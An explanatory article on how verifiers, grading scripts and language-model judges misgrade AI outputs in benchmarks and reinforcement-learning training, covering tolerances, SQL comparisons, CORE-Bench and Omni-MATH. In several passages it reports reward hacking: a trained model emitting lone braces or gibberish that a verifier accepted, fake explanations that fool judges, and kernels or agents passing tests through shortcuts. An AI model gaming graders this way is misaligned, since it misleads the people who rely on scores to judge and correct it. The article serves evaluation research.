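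The balance between false acceptances and false rejections depends on the model and the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a judge with a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2% on a set of 500 maths problems. It also cites the model AceMath-7B-RM, which erred the other way, rejecting 39.2% of correct responses and accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones. Researchers made the wrong answers in the second test by corrupting correct ones, so the two results are not directly comparable.

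### Verifiers as training rewards

A verifier's errors matter more when its verdicts train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, the verifier rewards the answers it accepts, and training makes similar answers more likely. Both the Huang and the Xu studies used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and each answer gets a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The method then calculates each answer's advantage, Aᵢ:

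Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / √(var(r) + ε)

The mean and variance are computed over the answers to that problem, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. If the verifier accepts both, each gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If it rejects one for its format, the other gets +2.65, but the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers, so training discourages a correct solution. If it rejects both, every reward and advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

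Xu and colleagues found that this last case was common early in training. Prime Verifier rejected all eight answers for about half of the problems, but language models that rechecked the answers found that only 35% of the problems had no correct answer. To recover the lost rewards, the researchers trained TinyV, a small model that rechecks whatever Prime Verifier rejects. It added about 6% to training time.

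TinyV's developers report that it improved results by up to 10 percentage points on their own benchmark, HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems they chose because the answers are hard to verify. On the other three benchmarks combined, the average gain was 0.2 points for one base model and 1.6 for the other. However, they graded those three benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which would have hidden any improvement in answers that it cannot recognise. They had also chosen training problems that produced false rejections, which gave TinyV the most room to help.

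Huang and colleagues found larger gains on ordinary maths benchmarks. Adding an off-the-shelf model to the rules raised the average score after training from 55.0% to 57.3%. But when they fine-tuned that model to be a better verifier, the advantage nearly disappeared, and the trained system's performance eventually collapsed. The same thing happened on Skywork-OR1. The first two columns of figures below show each verifier's errors on a fixed set of answers, and the last shows the score of a model trained with it:

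| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong | Average maths score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 12.3% | 1.2% | 58.7% |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 2.4% | 2.0% | 60.6% |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned verifier | 6.7% | 4.1% | 55.5% |

The fine-tuned verifier rejected about half as many correct answers as the rules did, yet it produced the worst model. During training, the model began giving answers that consisted of a single character such as "{", or a long run of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them. The model's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o judged fewer and fewer of the sampled answers correct. The fixed set hadn't exposed this weakness because it contained only genuine attempts at the problems. After training on a science dataset with the fine-tuned verifier, the model scored 35.9% on a separate test, slightly below its score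 of 36.4% before training.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers on a range of verifiers. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before deciding were easy to fool, and one accepted 77.9% of fake explanations. xVerify, which gives only a verdict, accepted about 1% or fewer of the answers of the main kinds, and a model trained with it showed no sign of exploiting it. But general-verifier, which also led to good results in training, accepted 28.5% of the fake explanations. A successful training run therefore does not show that a verifier is safe, because a stronger model might find the weakness. GPT-4o can be fooled too. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which single symbols and stock opening phrases raised its false-acceptance rate to 14.6%.

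The evidence does not settle whether false acceptances do more damage in training than false rejections. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which judges replaced unit tests as the source of rewards. A small judge recognised most correct programs but also accepted many wrong ones, and the model trained with it peaked at 0.704 on the real tests. With a larger, more discriminating judge, the peak was 0.871. The judges differed in more than one respect, and the paper does not claim to separate the effects of the two kinds of error.

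How much the choice of verifier matters also depends on the data. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong model-based verifier became important in training when answers were hard to check. Rules should be good enough for whole-number answers to competition problems, and they won't accept a lone brace as a correct answer, which can fool some model-based verifiers.

### Checking the final state

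Agents that operate websites and desktop software often change something instead of giving an answer, so a script can check for that change, such as the flight reservation in Anthropic's example. This avoids many text-matching faults. The agent's description of its work doesn't affect the result, and the quantity field on an order form holds the number 12 whether the agent typed "12" or picked it from a menu.

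But the script's author still has to decide which final states to accept. Suppose the task is to stop notifications from appearing during a presentation. An agent could turn notifications off or switch on a do-not-disturb mode, and a script that checks only whether notifications are off would reject the do-not-disturb solution. State checks can also accept work that violated the instructions. If a task requires a particular tool or forbids an intermediate step, the finished file may look the same whether or not the agent obeyed.

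Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often such graders wrongly fail an agent. They took 150 public traces that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, independently read every trace, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, and classified it as a genuine failure, a false rejection, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the traces, made up of all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure and 30 on which they agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. Where the two groups agreed, their verdict became the label, and where they differed, a majority vote decided it. The other 46 traces kept the models' shared verdict.

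| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failed runs | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a desktop computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
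| AssistantBench | Answer text from research on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

False rejections made up 10.7% of the recorded failures and broken tasks another 4.7%, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In one false rejection, a WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader failed it. No agent could have completed the broken tasks. In one, an AssistantBench agent looking for somewhere to eat met an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA on another. Another, from OSWorld, required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

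In most of the runs graded as failures, the agent had actually failed. The most common cause was an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same "ALL RESULTS" button 27 times while the page kept showing no results.

The audit does not show that checking a final state is more reliable than matching text. OSWorld uses state checks, and 14% of its recorded failures were false rejections, while AssistantBench matches text and had none. However, the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. WorkArena's good result may be due more to its business forms than to its grading method, since the forms tend to specify exact fields and values, leaving less room for valid alternatives.

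The benchmark samples are also small. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 failures, but a sample that size would contain none about one time in twenty even if the true rate were 12%. WebArena had 5 in 23, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

The reviewers often disagreed, too. On the 104 traces that everyone labelled, the number of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 8 for Claude to 21 for one of the human groups. The two human groups had a kappa of 0.59, while kappa between a human group and a model was only 0.19 to 0.32. Some disagreement was inevitable because the researchers had picked most of these traces for being contentious, but the 15.3% still depends partly on how they combined the labels. Reviewing without screenshots also lowered the number of false rejections found, from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude.

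Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their figures do not measure how often these benchmarks pass an agent that has not done the task, or what share of all successful runs the graders reject.

To accept every valid solution, a state check often has to test the effect the user wanted instead of one setting that produces it. In the presentation example, the script could send a notification and check whether it appears.

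## Numeric tolerances, output order and run-to-run variation

Scientific and data-analysis tasks often produce numbers, and two correct programs may differ in some digits because they add numbers in a different order, use different versions of a library or draw different random samples. A grading script therefore has to accept outputs within some maximum distance of the reference, called the tolerance.

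### The closeness rule

Many scripts use this rule:

|output − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|

The absolute tolerance is a fixed allowance, while the relative part grows with the size of the reference. NumPy, the usual Python package for numerical work, applies the rule in a function called `isclose`. Its default absolute tolerance is 10⁻⁸ and its default relative tolerance is 10⁻⁵, which give these verdicts:

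| Reference | Output | Difference | Largest difference allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000.9 | 0.9 | about 1 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 0.50001 | 0.00001 | about 0.000005 | Fail |
| 3 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁸ | Pass |
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | Fail |

The output in the third row is more than a thousand times too large, but it passes because the absolute tolerance is much larger than either number. Genetic studies often report p-values this small. If a question asked for such a p-value, a script with these defaults would accept almost any tiny number, including 0.

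Removing the absolute tolerance would fix that case but cause a problem when the reference is 0, because a relative tolerance then allows no error. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0, so a purely relative rule would reject it. The absolute tolerance should be larger than rounding error but smaller than any difference that matters in the task.

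Swapping the output and the reference can change the verdict, because the limit depends on the size of the reference and not the output. With a relative tolerance of 10% and no absolute tolerance, an output of 100 passes against a reference of 111, since the difference of 11 is below the limit of 11.1. An output of 111 fails against a reference of 100, where the limit is 10. Python's `math.isclose` avoids this by using the larger of the two numbers to set the limit. The swap hardly matters at small relative tolerances, but it can change verdicts at 5% or 10%.

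Some graders store a lower and an upper limit instead of a tolerance. Tu and colleagues report that the limits for BixBench question bix-51-q8 are reversed, which they list as a strong possible fault but not a confirmed one. If a script requires an answer to be at least 5 and at most 3, for example, no number can pass. A script could catch such mistakes by checking that each reference answer falls inside its own range.

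### Rounding and the order of arithmetic

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of the sum. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The difference is about 10⁻¹⁶, so even a very small tolerance covers it.

The error grows when a program adds many numbers at lower precision, as GPU kernels do. These are small programs that perform an operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. The KernelBench benchmark tests whether language models can write kernels faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its grader runs the new kernel and the PyTorch version on five random inputs and applies the closeness rule to every number in the results. Both tolerances are 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit numbers.

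*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is too strict for some correct kernels. A fast kernel splits a long sum into groups and adds them in parallel, so it rounds at different points from the reference. The paper estimates the resulting error as ε√N, where N is the number of values added and ε is the rounding error per step. For a million values and an ε of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the estimate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, just over the tolerance.

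The paper defines ε as 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, but its estimate uses twice that value. With the defined value, the expected error is 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit. The formula gives only the rough size of the error, so it is safer to conclude that correct kernels for very long sums are close enough to the limit for some to fail.

These rejections also distort the benchmark's measure of speed. *KernelBench-Verified* tested models at tolerances of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ and found that the stricter setting tended to exclude operations with long sums. Excluding them inflated the speed figures, which covered only the remaining kernels.

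A loose tolerance can be worse, because it can let wrong outputs pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a KernelBench task that computes softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. Each list has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The 16-bit tolerance of 10⁻² is about 4,000 times larger, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. Two model-written kernels in the study passed without doing the work. Nobody had trained the model to exploit the grader, but the paper warns that benchmarks like this one are tempting to use as a source of training rewards.

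A relative tolerance of 1% with almost no absolute tolerance would catch the zeros, as would checking that each list adds up to 1. Tightening the absolute tolerance to 10⁻⁴ would not help, because that is still 40 times the average share.

KernelBench's code, as quoted in the same paper, also seems to pass its two results to PyTorch's comparison function in the wrong order. It passes `output` first and `output_new` second, and the function scales the relative tolerance by the second. If `output_new` is the submitted kernel's result, as the name suggests, a larger wrong answer gets a larger tolerance. The effect is small at these tolerances, since a relative tolerance of 1% would allow an output 1.01% above the reference rather than 1%.

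*MultiKernelBench* (2025) sets both tolerances to a loose 10⁻², arguing that kernels may gain speed by using less precise numbers. This is reasonable if the specification allows lower precision, but if it requires full 32-bit accuracy, the tolerance will accept kernels that do not provide it. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) finds that benchmark authors pick these tolerances by hand, typically at 10 to 1,000 times the kernels' measured error.

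The tolerance is probably not the main problem with these tests, though. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compares the usual loose check with a stricter verifier. The two disagreed 1,501 times, and in all but 14 cases it was the stricter verifier that rejected the kernel. The paper concludes that the usual check mostly fails to test the right things. One of its arguments is that a merely stricter verifier would disagree in both directions, which is wrong because tightening a tolerance can only turn passes into failures. Its better argument is that most of the gap would close with a few checks that need no tolerance. These test whether a kernel handles infinities and invalid numbers properly, gives the same result each time and works on arrays of other sizes.

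### Correct items in a different order

Suppose the reference is [0.13, 0.47, 0.91] and a program returns [0.91, 0.47, 0.13]. A script that compares the lists position by position, with a tolerance of 0.01, rejects the output because the first and last numbers are each off by 0.78. Raising the tolerance to 0.78 would let it pass, but [0.5, 0.5, 0.5] would pass too. If the values must lie between 0 and 1, about 79% of possible lists would pass.

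Tu and colleagues mention tolerances that prove too strict only when a correct but differently ordered output is scored. It is easy to apply the wrong fix here, because "order" can mean the order of additions, which affects rounding, or the order of items in the output. If the difference comes from the order of additions, a slightly larger tolerance is the right fix. If the items are in a different order, the script needs to match them up before it applies any tolerance.

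How a grading script should match output values to reference values depends on what the numbers mean. When each value belongs to something with a name, such as a gene or a patient, the script should match by name. If gene A should have the value 0.91 and gene B 0.13, a program that swaps them is wrong, but sorting both lists before comparing them would hide the error.

Sorting works when the values are unlabeled numbers, such as the real solutions of an equation. Pairing the two lists in ascending order makes the largest difference between paired values as small as possible, so the script won't reject a list that another pairing would have accepted.

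That guarantee fails when each item has several parts. Suppose the reference contains the points (1.00, 5) and (1.01, 2), the output contains (1.01, 5) and (1.00, 2), and the tolerance is 0.02. Each output point is within the tolerance of a different reference point. But if the script sorts both lists by the first coordinate, it compares (1.00, 2) with (1.00, 5) and fails the output because the second coordinates differ by 3. The script should look for any one-to-one pairing in which every difference is within the tolerance. Standard algorithms can do this quickly even for long lists.

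The pairing has to be one-to-one. A script that only checks whether each output value is close to some reference value would accept [0.47, 0.47, 0.47] for the list above, although two of the three answers are missing.

Sometimes the order is part of the answer. ScienceAgentBench's task 12 asks for a ranked list of drugs, so a grading script that sorted the names alphabetically before comparing them would accept any ranking of the right drugs. A seven-day weather forecast also has to be in date order. If the instruction does not ask for an order and the materials do not imply one, the script should ignore order.

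### Database rows and tied results

In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a system translates an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader usually runs the system's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. SQL does not guarantee any row order unless the query contains an `ORDER BY` clause, so comparing row by row can reject a correct query. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the request is for all products in a table, and the reference query happens to return them in order of product number while the system's query does not. The paper does not use the example to estimate how often this happens.

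BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, avoids the problem by turning each result into a set, which has no order and no repeated rows. But wrong answers can then pass. If a shop made three sales at prices of 5, 5 and 8, and the question asks for the price of every sale, a query that removes duplicates returns only 5 and 8 but still passes, because both results become the same set. Rows in the wrong order also pass when the question asks for a specific order, as *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out.

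*UniQL* (2026) uses a better rule. Its grader compares rows in order when the query specifies an order, and otherwise ignores order but counts how many times each row appears. Anyone building such a grader should still check that the question requires the order, because the writer of a reference query may have added an `ORDER BY` clause only for convenience.

Column order is harder to settle. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) treats two results as equal if they differ only in column order. There is a good reason to do so in Spider, another common benchmark, where *Fundamental Challenges* found many reference queries whose columns are in a different order from the question. Requiring the reference's order would penalise a system for following the question. But if a question asks for home goals and then away goals, a grader that ignores column order would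 accept a query that returns them in reverse, which would turn a 2–1 win into a 1–2 defeat.

Ties cause false rejections even when the rest of the comparison is sound. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) describes a Spider question in which several rows tie for first place. The question doesn't specify how to handle ties, but the reference query uses `LIMIT` to return only one row. If two students share the highest grade, for instance, a query that returns both fails, as does one that returns only the student the reference query omits.

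An earlier paper, *SPARQLing Database Queries from Intermediate Question Decompositions* (2021), dealt with this by changing the grader. When one query ends in `ORDER BY … LIMIT 1`, the grader checks only that its single row appears somewhere in the other result. This accepts a query that returns both top students, but as described, it would also accept a query that returns every student in the school. A safer grader would remove the limit, find all the rows tied for first place, and reject any result that contains a row outside that group. It could then accept any one of the tied rows or all of them, unless the question specifies which to return.

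Near-ties cause a related problem in rankings based on calculated scores. If the scores of the fifth and sixth drugs differ by less than the rounding error, their order may change from one computer to another. A script that checks the top five should accept either drug in fifth place, so it needs the scores as well as the names.

### Labels and signs that carry no meaning

Clustering programs divide data into groups and number the groups arbitrarily. If the reference labels five samples [0, 0, 1, 1, 2] and a submission labels them [2, 2, 0, 0, 1], the groups are the same, although no labels match. A script can look for the one-to-one renaming of labels that gives the best match. It can also check, for every pair of samples, whether both answers put them in the same group.

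Renaming is wrong when the labels have fixed meanings. If 0 stands for healthy and 1 for diseased, a model that gets every patient wrong would get a perfect score after the script swapped the labels.

Principal component analysis, a common way of summarising data with many variables, has a similar ambiguity. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, but a direction and its exact opposite describe the same line. One library may return (0.6, 0.8) and another (−0.6, −0.8), and both are correct. The script should flip the sign of the whole component if that improves the match, and then apply its tolerance. Comparing the absolute value of each number would wrongly accept (0.6, −0.8), which is a different direction. If two components explain the same amount of variation, their directions are arbitrary within the plane they share, so the script should compare the planes.

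### CORE-Bench and the zero-width interval

Some programs give different answers each time because they use random numbers. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, has an explicit rule for this. It uses code and data from 90 papers, with questions about the results, such as a model's accuracy after a certain amount of training. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the software, run the code and find the answers. It passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly.

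The team ran each paper's code three times by hand and used the results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain 95% of future valid runs:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their results. The 1 under the square root accounts for variation in the new run, and the 1/n accounts for error in the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when there are fewer runs. With three runs, t is 4.30 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval is the mean ± 4.97s. If the runs gave accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the script would accept any accuracy from about 0.77 to 0.87.

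Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, and the rule worked as intended for those. For the other numerical answers, s was zero and the interval shrank to a single number. This was much too strict, because an agent that ran the code correctly on a different machine could fail over a difference in the last decimal place.

Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, found these errors while testing Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's team confirmed them in a post called *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model's score went through three stages:

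| Stage | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent scaffold | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code scaffold, automatic grading | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code scaffold, after manual review | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

The new scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions to work as an agent) accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from 42% to 95%. Corrections to grading and tasks account for the rest. Anthropic describes the rise as a single jump after fixing bugs and changing the scaffold, which could suggest that grading mattered more than it did. The scores come from the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, and the task counts are calculated from them.

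The counts do not quite fit the team's description. The post says reviewers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that depended on a dead download link. Adding eight passes to 35 would give 43 out of 44, or 97.7%, but the post says the agent still failed two tasks. The figures work if either the removed task or one of the eight had already counted as a pass. The post does not say which.

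Bad tolerances account for only part of the 18-point rise. Some of the eight tasks had ambiguous questions, and in others the agent used a valid method the team had not expected. The team says such errors were hard to see when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader could reject.

### What the later CORE-Bench audit found

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rechecked the benchmark, using language models to search agents' traces. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, three had unclear or faulty questions, one had a wrong reference answer and four were impossible to solve or reproduce. In another search, they found 20 tasks where an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper, for example by reading it from an existing file. Four tasks were in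 both groups, so 31 had at least one problem. The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten, which left 39 in version 1.1.

The shortcuts cast some doubt on the 95% score. The manual review in the earlier post corrected the grader's rejections, so it could raise the score but was unlikely to catch unearned passes. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7% on version 1.1, but the tasks are different, so the drop does not show how many of the original passes came from shortcuts.

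Version 1.1 keeps the prediction interval but extends each end by NumPy's default tolerance. For a reference of 0.85 that never varies, the script now accepts answers within about 0.0000085, which is enough for most rounding differences between machines. It also accepts an unrounded answer when the reference is rounded.

Neither change, as the paper describes it, would fix the best-known example. Anthropic says the original grader penalised an answer of 96.12 when it expected 96.124991…. The two numbers differ by about 0.005, but NumPy's default tolerance for a number of that size is only about 0.001. The rounding rule doesn't help because the agent rounded and the reference did not. The script accepts both forms for one question about a similar measure, but only because the team added the second answer by hand.

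A general rule would round the reference to the number of decimal places in the agent's answer, so that 96.12 matches. It would also need a minimum precision, or an agent could answer "96" and pass. The simplest solution is to state the required number of decimal places in the question.

The team also edited questions with more than one right answer. One asks which two cell types have the highest correlation, and the grader now accepts their names in either order because the order doesn't affect the correlation.

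Three identical runs do not prove that a result never varies. One question required agents to identify the highest line at a certain point in a plot. All three manual runs gave the same label, but several agents failed the question without making any visible mistake. When the team ran the code twice more, the answer changed. If a program gives its usual answer 70% of the time, three runs will all give that answer about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The team would need nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an alternative answer that appears in 30% of runs, and 29 runs for one that appears in 10%.

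Repeating the same procedure on the same computer can also miss variation that affects agents. In one task, the original script sets its random seed, the number that determines its sequence of random numbers, at the start. An agent that runs only the relevant calculation gets different random samples and a different p-value. In another task, the answer depends on whether the agent uses Python 3.6, as in the paper, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries.

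### Setting a tolerance from valid runs

A tolerance should therefore be based on runs that differ in all the ways the specification allows. If the agent may choose its random seed, library versions or method, the runs should include different choices of each. The benchmark's author can then measure the spread of valid results and set the tolerance a little wider.

The number of runs makes a large difference to the width of a prediction interval:

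| Valid runs | 95% prediction interval | Accepted range if the mean is 0.82 and s is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | mean ± 4.97s | 0.770 to 0.870 |
| 5 | mean ± 3.04s | 0.790 to 0.850 |
| 10 | mean ± 2.37s | 0.796 to 0.844 |
| 20 | mean ± 2.14s | 0.799 to 0.841 |

An agent that skips a data preparation step and gets 0.78 would pass with an interval based on three runs but fail with one based on five or more. A small sample can also make the interval too narrow. If the results follow a normal distribution, about one in 12 sets of three runs will have an s less than 0.3 times the true standard deviation. The script would then reject more than one in eight valid runs, even if the mean was exactly right.

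The interval also needs a minimum width, so that identical runs do not produce a tolerance of zero. The minimum should cover floating-point error and any rounding the question permits. Even a perfect 95% interval rejects 5% of valid answers. If a task has two questions whose answers vary independently between runs, and both answers must fall within their intervals, nearly 10% of valid attempts would fail.

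*MKEvolve* (2026) sets tolerances for GPU kernels by running a correct version 20 times, taking the largest error, and adding three standard deviations of the errors. If the largest error were 0.004 and the standard deviation 0.0005, the tolerance would be 0.0055. This method protects correct outputs well from being rejected, but it doesn't account for how close wrong outputs are to correct ones.

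In the same paper, for example, an absolute tolerance of 10⁻³ rejected every correct output for an attention block, a sequence of operations used in language models. A tolerance of 10⁻² was usable but missed two of five bugs. Later operations can reduce the effect of an earlier mistake, so a faulty kernel's final output may be as close to the reference as a correct kernel's.

*MKEvolve* therefore checks the result of each operation separately, with a tolerance specific to that operation. This suits its own kernels, which it builds in separate parts. It would not work for a kernel that combines several operations for speed, since such a kernel may never produce the intermediate results, and requiring them would reject a valid approach.

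A tolerance should generally be wide enough to accept the variation among valid answers and narrow enough to reject the nearest plausible wrong answer. A task author can find that wrong answer by working out what common mistakes would produce. One CORE-Bench task requires a particular accuracy measure from an analysis that produces four, and agents running GPT-5.4 sometimes reported the wrong one. Those agents would have passed under any tolerance wide enough to include both the correct value and the one they reported.

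When valid and invalid answers overlap, changing the tolerance reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Averaging several runs can reduce both. For example, the drug-toxicity task in ScienceAgentBench requires a score of at least 0.77. Suppose a good method averages 0.775 and a slightly inadequate one averages 0.768, each with a standard deviation of 0.005 across random seeds. On a single run, the good method fails about 16% of the time and the inadequate one passes about 34% of the time. Averaging four runs lowers those rates to about 2% and 21%. This takes four times as much computing, and it works only if the grader can rerun the submitted program with different seeds.

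## Language-model judges tied to one reference answer

A valid answer reached by a different but equally sound method can differ from the reference in ways that no tolerance or sorting rule would cover. Language-model judges should handle such answers better than scripts, since they can read an explanation and recognise an approach that the benchmark's author did not think of. In practice, how well they do so depends largely on what else they read.

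A judge's prompt usually contains the task, the system's output, grading instructions and either a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of points to look for. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as a judge of maths answers. The judge extracted the final answer from each response, explained whether it matched the reference, and returned a verdict. The researchers instructed it to always treat the reference as correct.

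That instruction makes the judge check whether an output matches the reference instead of whether it is right. The two results can differ if the reference is wrong or is only one of several right answers. A rubric can narrow the grading further by awarding points for the steps the author took, so that an output with the right result loses marks for using a different method.

### Two sound analyses, one recorded number

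One BixBench task compares gene activity in disease samples and controls. According to Tu and colleagues, the author's program includes sex as a covariate to separate differences due to sex from those due to the disease. The question did not mention sex.

Suppose the question is how many genes differ significantly between the groups. (The numbers here are invented.) An analysis that adjusts for sex finds 1,310 genes, and one that doesn't finds 1,240. Adjusting is sensible if sex affects many of the genes or if one group has more women. Leaving sex out is also defensible if the groups are balanced and there are few samples, because each covariate leaves less data for estimating everything else. If the rubric lists only "1,310 genes", the judge will fail the second analysis. A tolerance of 6% would pass it, but would also pass a program that used the wrong significance threshold and found 1,260.

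A better judge could not solve this from the number alone, because either a sound analysis or a bug could produce 1,240. It would also need the method and a rubric for which methods are acceptable.

The experts who re-reviewed the question added the sex covariate to its wording. This makes the recorded number the only right answer, but the task no longer tests whether a system would include sex without being told to. They made a similar change to a question about "KEGG enrichment", which looks for unusually active biological pathways. The phrase could mean a test on a list of significant genes or on a ranking of all genes, and the two can give different results.

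Tu and colleagues audited 50 BixBench tasks and say the most frequent problem was vague instructions combined with rubrics tied to one implementation. However, only one of their five auditor models labelled any fault as judge bias.

### Why judges need references

Removing the reference would prevent anchoring, but the judge would then have to solve the task itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) tested reference-guided grading, in which the judge wrote its own answer before seeing the output, then used that answer as the reference. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites this study among the evidence that references improve grading, along with later work in which judges without a reference agreed less with experts and accepted more wrong answers.

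*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that when judges used their own answers as references, they became much better at spotting wrong answers to questions they could solve. They became worse at grading answers to questions they got wrong, because they penalised answers that might have been correct. A judge therefore most needs a reference from another source on questions it cannot solve.

Ma and colleagues' own experiments show how much a good reference can help. They studied judges that check the values an agent puts into a tool call, such as the ID of a car it wants to rent. In one example, the ID came from a search result 8,560 characters long. All four judges rejected the ID because they saw only the first 1,000 characters, and it appeared later. The researchers then had a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed ID, and write down what the value should be and where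 it came from. With this reference in their prompts, all four judges accepted the ID.

The same thing happened in a controlled test on 257 requests that hid the source of the correct value and left wrong values visible. The judges' AUROC was between 40 and 49, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With the derived references, it was above 98.

Judges also tended to reject correct default values that the user had not mentioned, even when they could see the default in the tool's documentation, so missing information was only part of the problem. Restating the default changed acceptance by at most about six percentage points, but a reference that explained why the default applied raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%.

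### The Omni-MATH study

*Omni-MATH* (2024) introduces a set of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems and Omni-Judge, a small model trained to compare responses with the reference answers. As evidence that Omni-Judge worked, the paper reports that it ranked models in the same order as GPT-4o did. But a judge can rank models correctly while getting many individual verdicts wrong, and agreement with GPT-4o would not reveal mistakes that both judges make.

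Ballon and colleagues first cleaned the benchmark. A mathematician read every problem, and the team edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for this kind of grading, mostly because they asked for a proof or an estimate or depended on an image. Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded the answers:

| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge |
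|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro came first with one judge and third with the other. The gap between its two scores grew from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12 points on the hardest.

GPT-5's two scores are a point apart, but the judges gave opposite verdicts on 338 of its answers. Based on the percentages, Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. These disagreements nearly cancelled out in GPT-5's scores but not in Gemini's.

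Two PhD-level mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 disagreements to decide which judge was wrong. Omni-Judge was wrong in 86 and GPT-5 mini in 12. Ballon and colleagues then excluded errors caused by the dataset and reported, as their headline figure, that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements (81 of 84, according to the published counts).

If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misjudged about 290 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 7%, and GPT-5 mini misjudged about 1%. The 96.4% figure is therefore not Omni-Judge's error rate across all answers. The 7% and 1% estimates leave out any answers that both judges got wrong. The mathematicians also consulted a panel of language models on some difficult cases, and the panel included GPT-5, whose answers they were checking.

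Omni-Judge's main weakness was in deciding whether two expressions were equal. For a problem about a conical flask, the reference was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. These are the same number, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer. A harder case had a sum as its reference:

min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

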